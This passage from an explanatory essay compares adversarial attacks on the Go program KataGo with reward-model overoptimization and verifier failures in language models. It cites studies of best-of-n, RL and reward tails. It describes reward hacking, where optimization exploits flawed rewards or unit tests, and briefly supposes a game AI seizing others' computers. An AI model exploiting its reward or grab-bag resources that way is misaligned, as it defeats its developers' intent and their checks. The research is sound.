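| After nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates show that every version was still vulnerable to rings, but they can't be used to rank the defences because the attacks used different amounts of computing power. The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81% of its games when the program used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096.

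Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits but worked less well against longer searches. It works even though KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves this rule forbids.

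No published test appears to show a strong Go program withstanding newly trained adversaries, and KataGo's networks have changed since 2024. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing badly, even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark suggests the weakness survives, but it wasn't a test of a particular network. All these attacks target Go programs, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be unusually vulnerable.

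### The error distribution depends on who picks the positions

An evaluator's error on a given position is fixed, so its errors have a distribution only once someone specifies how to draw the positions. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of drawing position $s$, with score $v(s)$ and true value $V(s)$, the share of errors larger than $x$ is

$$P_\mu(|v-V|>x)=\sum_{s:\,|v(s)-V(s)|>x}\mu(s).$$

Changing $\mu$ can completely change the answer for the same evaluator. For example, at the end of the games against the passing adversary, about 99% of KataGo's evaluations were wrong by nearly the whole scale.

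Such errors must be much rarer in ordinary play, where rings hardly ever arise. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited rings in the three years that players had been using KataGo. But results from ordinary play can't rule out rare errors, because losing one extra game in a thousand would lower KataGo's rating by only about 0.7 Elo points.

Defeats in ordinary play don't necessarily come from outliers either. In July 2026 the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin started with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin won the second game by choosing an opening that left less room on the board and then protecting the lead. This is a sensible way to use a handicap, and it can work even if KataGo has no blind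 spot.

A trained opponent can make a rare error common because it influences the game on every turn. Suppose one game in a million would normally reach a position that exposes a particular flaw in the engine. The best of a thousand random games would reach such a position at most one time in a thousand. But if each of the opponent's moves doubles the chance of reaching one, twenty moves make it almost certain.

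The positions inside KataGo's own search tree matter most for whether search is safe, and they are the least studied. KataGo's evaluator gives a doomed ring a very high score, so on KataGo's own turns the search favors moves that lead there. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same evaluator, which scores these positions as almost certainly lost for the opponent. The search therefore mostly explores replies other than the ones a real adversary plays.

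A search from an ordinary position therefore probably contains few doomed rings, but if a ring is already nearly surrounded, almost every position in the search may contain one. Nobody appears to have counted them, although a program could detect rings automatically and count how many KataGo evaluates during normal games. Other errors matter too. KataGo lost games to the exact Go solver, which set no traps, so it can reach some serious errors without an adversary's help.

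### Does self-play cause the blind spots?

If the evaluator wrongly scores a position as lost for one side, the search steers that side away from it in self-play, so the training games rarely include the data that could correct the error. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested to Wang and colleagues that Go programs struggle with ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare.

The passing games support this explanation. The adversary's network, which had trained on many such endings, predicted the final score to within about 2 points, while KataGo's network was off by about 223. Since the two networks are of a similar kind, KataGo's could presumably have learned to evaluate these positions if its training had included them.

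Grupen and colleagues found more evidence in small games with known solutions. They made AlphaZero play 100,000 games in which it always chose the move its search ranked lowest. These games reached positions that would have been rare in normal training. The researchers collected 10,241 endgame positions with large errors in noughts and crosses on a 4×4 board, and 52,768 in Connect Four. The typical error was about 1.6 in the first game and 1.5 in the second, out of a possible 2. Three separately trained networks all evaluated the 4×4 positions wrongly, so an accident in one training run can't explain the errors. The researchers didn't report how many positions they checked, so the counts don't give an error rate.

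AlphaZero's evaluations also changed when Grupen and colleagues rotated or reflected the board, which should make no difference. They trained a version that learned from the rotated or reflected positions where its evaluations disagreed most and sometimes chose moves directly by value. This cut the average squared error on the difficult 4×4 positions from 2.63 to 1.20. Part of the improvement may not come from the training method, because the researchers chose these positions for being ones the original networks got wrong, and a new network would probably do better on them anyway.

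They also measured how far AlphaZero's policy and values contradict each other. They converted the values of the positions one move ahead into move probabilities, then used KL divergence to measure how far these probabilities were from the policy's. The new training method reduced the divergence by 76% on the difficult 4×4 positions.

This measure is hard to interpret, because values between −1 and +1 can make the best move at most 7.4 times as probable as the worst. A confident policy will therefore seem inconsistent with even perfect values. In ordinary noughts and crosses, the version trained from random positions had much more accurate values than normal AlphaZero, but its policy and values seemed less consistent with each other. Errors measured against known results are better evidence of blind spots.

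The strongest objection to the self-play explanation is that KataGo remained vulnerable after it had trained on rings. In Tseng and colleagues' nine-round defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games in each round against an adversary, but the next adversary still won by capturing a ring. The new rings differed in size, location or the stones inside them. A human can defend against all of them in much the same way, but KataGo's defence against one kind often failed against another.

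Missing examples can therefore explain how the error arose, but not why it was so hard to remove. The networks seem to have learned about particular rings without learning the general rule that a ring is as easy to capture as any other group. Even the nine rounds probably covered few of the enormous number of kinds of rings, but beginners learn the rule from a handful of examples, so the networks also generalise poorly.

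The transformer was vulnerable too, which counts against the idea that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues therefore consider self-play a likely remaining cause. But every program they trained, including the transformer, learned through self-play, so their experiment can't show whether the cause is self-play or a more general weakness of neural networks.

### Which kind of Goodhart?

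The attacks are examples of adversarial Goodhart, since an opponent deliberately steers the game into positions where KataGo's score is wrong. The weakness they exploit is closer to extremal Goodhart, because the score matches a position's true value well in familiar positions but poorly in a certain kind of unfamiliar one.

Regressional Goodhart doesn't explain the ring attack, because the same feature produces the same error each time. Lowering all high scores towards the average wouldn't help, because a position with a doomed ring would still get the same score as a real win. Most of KataGo's everyday errors may behave like light-tailed noise, and the attacks aren't evidence against that.

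It is less clear whether KataGo's own search suffers from extremal Goodhart when no adversary is present. The adversary achieved its 97% win rate by learning to find positions that KataGo loses, whereas KataGo's search looks for positions that its evaluator scores highly. To tell whether ordinary search also selects for extreme errors, one would need to know how many of its highest-scoring positions are really won.

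## Do reward models for language models make the same kind of errors?

Researchers have run the equivalent experiment on language models. They replace the engine's evaluator with a reward model, pick the highest-scoring of $n$ answers (best-of-$n$), and check whether higher scores still mean better answers as $n$ grows. Developers also use reward models in training, where reinforcement learning gradually adjusts a language model so that its answers score higher.

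### How the true score rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because paying people to judge thousands of answers is expensive. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then selected answers by the score of one of these smaller "proxy" models and recorded the gold scores of those answers.

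They measured selection pressure by the KL divergence between the original language model and the model after selection. If the original model gives an answer $y$ with probability $P_0(y)$ and the new one with probability $P(y)$, the divergence in nats is

$$D=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)} .$$

For best-of-n, this depends only on $n$. If $q$ is again the rank by score, from 0 to 1, the original model's answers are spread evenly over $q$, while the winner has density $nq^{n-1}$. Leaving ties aside, the divergence is

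$$\int_0^1 nq^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nq^{n-1}\right)dq=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

That is 1.40 nats for 10 answers, 5.91 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

As the divergence grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{D}$, these curves fit the gain in gold score over the original model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

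RL stands for reinforcement learning. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 answers, with a gain of 1.25. The gain falls only to 1.16 at 60,000 answers and reaches zero at about 200 billion.

The researchers found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores fell less. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence with 1.2 billion parameters as with 6 billion.

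Reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers or to make them worse. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores. Divergence is therefore a poor way to compare selection pressure between methods.

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to Goodhart's law. If errors were normal and independent of the true reward, the gold score would be a fixed fraction of the proxy score. The proxy score grows roughly linearly with $d$, so the gold score would too, but less steeply. They attribute the difference between the two slopes to regressional Goodhart. That doesn't explain the bend in the curve, $\beta$, which they expect to be mostly extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep favoring length after extra words have stopped helping.

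This reading fits the curves, but the researchers didn't examine individual errors to confirm it. The best-of-n curve eventually falls below zero, meaning the selected answers are worse than a random pick, and independent errors can't cause that. In the example above, though, reaching that point would take more samples than anyone could ever draw.

### More data and larger models

Later studies found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve from the reinforcement learning work also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training didn't stop the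 overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the effect of the amount of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 8,192 answers per question. The best gold score that selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

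They also prove a limit that would explain this. Suppose the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no method can improve the expected true reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the question. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more selection pressure can't raise the limit, because the training data don't contain enough information about which answers are best. More data helps very slowly. Doubling the limit would take roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, a trillion instead of a thousand.

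The limit does not explain why the gold score falls. With a well-calibrated reward model, answers in this setting would stop improving but not get worse.

### What a divergence penalty can prevent

Developers usually limit overoptimization by penalising divergence from the original model. They train the language model to maximise the average reward minus $\lambda D$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep writing the kind of answers that the reward model scores accurately.

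Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely if rewards have a heavy tail. However high an average reward and however small a divergence you choose, some model achieves both. It only has to be slightly more likely to write a few answers that have enormous rewards. If those rewards are errors, the quality of its answers hardly changes.

The table shows why the tail matters. In the first two rows, the chance that an original answer's reward exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$. In the last row, rewards follow a standard normal distribution.

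| Reward tail | Answers written more often | Their original share | Their new share | Gain in average reward | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Reward above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Power law | Reward above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| Normal | Reward above 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 100 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With a power law, going further into the tail gives the same gain in average reward with ever less divergence. Rare high rewards aren't high enough to make up for the divergence needed to reach them when the distribution is normal. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light tails in general, a limit on divergence also limits the average reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on divergence raises true quality without limit.

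The heavy-tail result shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow during training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. For a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

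### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues then looked at the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). They also had the chatbot Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 shorter texts and scored these with Starling.

The small model's rewards for random sequences were approximately normal, and so were Starling's for the texts that Llama wrote. Starling's rewards for random sequences had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one clear outlier, but they were compatible with an exponential tail. Most of the evidence therefore suggests light tails.

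These are the tails of the reward, but the theory is about the tails of the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce one only if equally heavy-tailed true values cancelled them out. The samples are also too small to reveal very rare errors.

To look further into the tail, the researchers ran a program that repeatedly changes a text's tokens to raise Starling's reward. The best text it found scored 2.24, and Llama would write that text with a probability of about 1 in $10^{582}$. A model that wrote it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. The paper puts the resulting gain in average reward at about 0.026, but its own formula uses an ordinary reward of 0.33, which gives 0.019. The published figure would be right if the ordinary reward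 were −0.33. For the same divergence, best-of-n could choose from about 1.7 million answers, which would raise a normally distributed reward by about five standard deviations.

So this text is no use for the trick in the table. But the program searched only for high rewards and ignored how likely Llama was to write the text. A plausible answer with a somewhat lower but equally mistaken reward would be far more dangerous, and nothing in the search favored finding one.

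### Why light tails don't prevent a decline

If reward models have light-tailed errors, and independent light-tailed errors are harmless, the gold score shouldn't have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think it most likely fell because the errors depend on the quality of the answer. The features that earn an undeserved reward may also make an answer worse, as padding does. Kwa and colleagues also mention the simpler possibilities that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

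If a reward model's errors depend on whether an answer is right, that alone can make the highest-scoring answers mostly wrong. In the earlier example, scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25 for wrong ones. If half of all answers are right, a histogram of all the scores would look unremarkable. But 74% of answers scoring above 2 are right, compared with 27% of those above 6 and fewer than 2% of those above 8. Only about one answer in two million scores above 6, so the reward model would appear to work to someone who sampled 16,000.

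Yano and colleagues found signs of this in real scores. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. As n increased, best-of-n accuracy rose steadily in some cases, levelled off in others, and in some rose and then fell.

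They also tested a way to stop sampling before accuracy falls. Their program fits two bell curves to the scores as answers come in, without information about which answers are right. If the curve with the lower mean is also wider, the program estimates when wrong answers will start to get the top score and stops sampling there. This improved accuracy on problems where best-of-n would have declined. The method can't help when wrong answers have the higher average score, because it relies on them having the lower one.

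*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much a reward model's errors matter at different levels of answer quality, assuming that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the reward model ranks the best tenth of answers correctly and misgrades the rest, strong optimization still ends up at the best answer. If it only reverses the order within the best tenth, strong optimization ends up at an answer of quality 0.9. The calculation gives equally good answers equal scores, so it leaves out an important danger, which is that some poor answers may by chance score higher than others that are just as poor.

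Their remedy was to train on better examples. They had GPT-4.1 write grading criteria for each question, then refine them by identifying what distinguished several excellent answers from one another. A language model trained on the refined criteria beat a comparison model on 39.7% of general questions, up from 31.3% with the original criteria. On medical questions, the rate rose from 21.7% to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so they don't test for mistakes it makes both when writing criteria and when judging answers.

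Other researchers change how answers are selected. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that, under mild conditions, best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is the best possible method for winning comparisons against other answers. It can still favor answers that exploit the reward model's flaws, so they propose a variant that provably avoids this. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a more pessimistic selection rule and notes that combining several reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it.

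### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Many systems generate answers until one passes a check, rather than ranking them. The check may be a set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran much more thorough tests on programs that had passed the standard tests for two collections of programming problems. Some failed. One was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It had passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

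Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for how far repeated attempts can get. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, $\tau$ the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, then after $N$ attempts it submits a right one with probability

$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad s=\tau p+f(1-p).$$

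The success rate never exceeds $\tau p/s$, however large $N$ gets. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. For a problem that the model solves one time in ten, the limit is 69%. For a problem that it solves one time in a hundred, the success rate is 7.7% after 10 attempts and 16.8% after 100, and further attempts add almost nothing.

In this formula, more attempts don't reduce the chance of success, but they can still do harm if submitting a wrong answer is worse than submitting none. Stroebl and colleagues found that when the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four language models they tested. The models solve the easy problems in the first few attempts, so later attempts mostly go to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

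Stronger language models write fewer wrong programs, but the ones they write are harder for tests to catch. Iyengar finds that the share of wrong programs the tests accept rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' report that stronger models' accepted programs are wrong less often. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85%, Iyengar's rates make 12% of the weak model's accepted programs wrong, but only 5% of the strong model's. The error rate of the same tests therefore depends on which model writes the programs, just as a Go evaluator's error rate depends on how the positions are chosen.

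A score that works well on one kind of question can also fail on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak checkers. On a set of mathematics problems, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language models judged the answers. On difficult science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, which was worse than asking a single judge once.

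### Searching through steps of reasoning

Some systems apply game search directly to language models. According to *DeepSearch* (2025), programs such as AlphaGo inspired these systems. Each position is a partial solution to a problem, and each move is a possible next step. A learned score guides MCTS or a simpler search towards promising steps. An outcome reward model scores only complete solutions, while a process reward model scores each step.

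The step scores can come from final outcomes, as they do in a value network. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes systems that learn to score partial solutions only from whether the final answers were right, and others that use MCTS to label individual steps automatically. This avoids paying people to check each step, but it can reward a bad step that happened to lead to the right answer, much as a losing position gets a good label when the opponent blunders.

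According to the survey, mathematics is ideal for MCTS because its answers are easy to check. A misleading step score only wastes time if the search reaches a final answer and can check it, but without that check the score determines which answer the system gives. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) finds that most of these systems explore some parts of the tree too much and others too little. It combines several step scorers to make the guidance more reliable, which helps to the extent that the scorers make different mistakes.

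### How the errors compare with those in games

A game search can replace estimates with exact results, as Leela's did when it reached checkmate. Proof checkers provide similarly exact results when language models write formal mathematical proofs, because they accept only valid ones. For most other tasks, a longer search ends in another score from the same reward model. Even unit tests, which look like exact results, can pass code that doesn't do what the programmer wants.

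Board games also have an opponent, whose refutations can expose an overrated move. Best-of-n has no opponent, so one large overestimate is enough to make a bad answer win. Unit tests resemble refutations in that one failed test is enough to reject a program, but someone chose those tests in advance, whereas an opponent looks for the weakness of the particular move.

Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model is more like the attacks on KataGo than like KataGo's own search. Both the attacks and reinforcement learning repeatedly adjust one model against another that doesn't change, so behavior that exploits the fixed model's flaws becomes more common. This may be why overoptimization is easy to produce in language models, while engines keep improving with more search.

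The labels also come from different sources. A value network learns from game results, which the rules decide, and stronger players make those results more accurate. Reward models usually learn from people's judgements, and people may prefer an answer that only looks right. Random mistakes in the labels do less harm than mistakes that most people share, which don't average out. When Aouad and colleagues made a third of their labels disagree with the gold model at random, performance still grew with the amount of data in much the same way. Experiments with a gold model can't measure shared mistakes, because they define the gold score as the truth.

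Reward models most resemble game engines in repeating the same bias. KataGo misjudges many positions that contain the same ring, and reward models misjudge many answers that share a feature such as length. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. The judges accepted a wrong answer 51% of the time on average, so if their mistakes had been independent, only about 15% of the answers would have fooled six or more. Replacing a single judgement with a majority vote over nine therefore made almost no difference on these problems. It raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points on science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less.

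KataGo and Stockfish can partly correct such a bias during a game, because they compare their evaluations with a deeper search. A reward model that scores a finished essay has no deeper search to compare with, so someone has to collect new judgements, which help only if they don't contain the same bias.

### What game engines imply for other kinds of optimization

People who discuss AI safety online have drawn opposite lessons from game engines. Some argue that the network's evaluations are only approximations, and that a longer search would correct their errors. They reason that MCTS reaches more finished games as it continues, and with unlimited time would cover the whole game tree and find the exact result of every position. Supporters point out that Go programs with a lead give up territory to make the win safer, which suggests that they optimize for winning rather than for a proxy such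 as the size of the lead.

Others reply that no engine gets near this limit. In a real game, most of the scores in the tree come from the network rather than finished games, so the network largely determines what the program pursues. The evidence supports each side in different kinds of position. In simple chess endings, where the search can soon reach exact results, a modest search removes nearly all mistakes. In positions with a doomed ring, KataGo sometimes chose a losing move even after a billion visits. The mathematical guarantee is correct, but it gives no estimate of how long the correction takes.

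The policy network may also keep AlphaGo's search away from strange positions that the evaluator overrates, much as a divergence penalty would. AlphaGo played much better with a policy network than without one, and the network directs the search towards moves that strong players would consider. The more ordinary explanation for the improvement is that ignoring bad moves saves time, so the search can look further ahead. Protection from the evaluator's errors doesn't seem essential, since Stockfish has no policy network, and in Connect Four, minimax without a policy improved as it searched deeper.

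Another argument is that AlphaGo's errors differ in kind from those caused by a badly specified goal. A city might measure its mosquito control by sending people out to count mosquitoes. Slightly inaccurate counts would lead it to spend a little too much or too little, and better counts would fix this. Better equipment wouldn't help if an official bribed the counters. AlphaGo's errors are like the inaccurate counts, because its developers wanted it to win at Go and the rules define exactly what winning means. Improving the evaluator therefore brings the program closer to what they wanted.

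One objection is that even AlphaGo's goal leaves things out. Its developers presumably wouldn't want it to seize other people's computers to play better, but the definition of winning doesn't rule that out, and AlphaGo avoids it only because it can't do it. The comparison also understates evaluation errors. KataGo has the right goal, but it still scored lost positions as nearly certain wins and remained vulnerable after training on them.

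The strongest reason to be cautious about the analogy is that the rules of Go supply a ground truth that many tasks lack. Anyone can play out a Go position to the end and learn who won. Nobody can do that with advice or a plan for a company, at least not before acting on it. Stroebl and colleagues note that perfect checkers are unavailable in most fields. Where one exists, as for formal proofs, a language model can search much as a game engine does, and errors in its scores for individual steps mostly waste time.

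Developers can collect new human judgements as the language model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate from their reinforcement learning curve that splitting the same total optimization into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add $\beta d\ln k$ to the gold score. They didn't test this estimate, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. By their account, retraining would reduce the damage from extremal Goodhart but not from regressional Goodhart. It also wouldn't correct mistakes that the human judges keep making.
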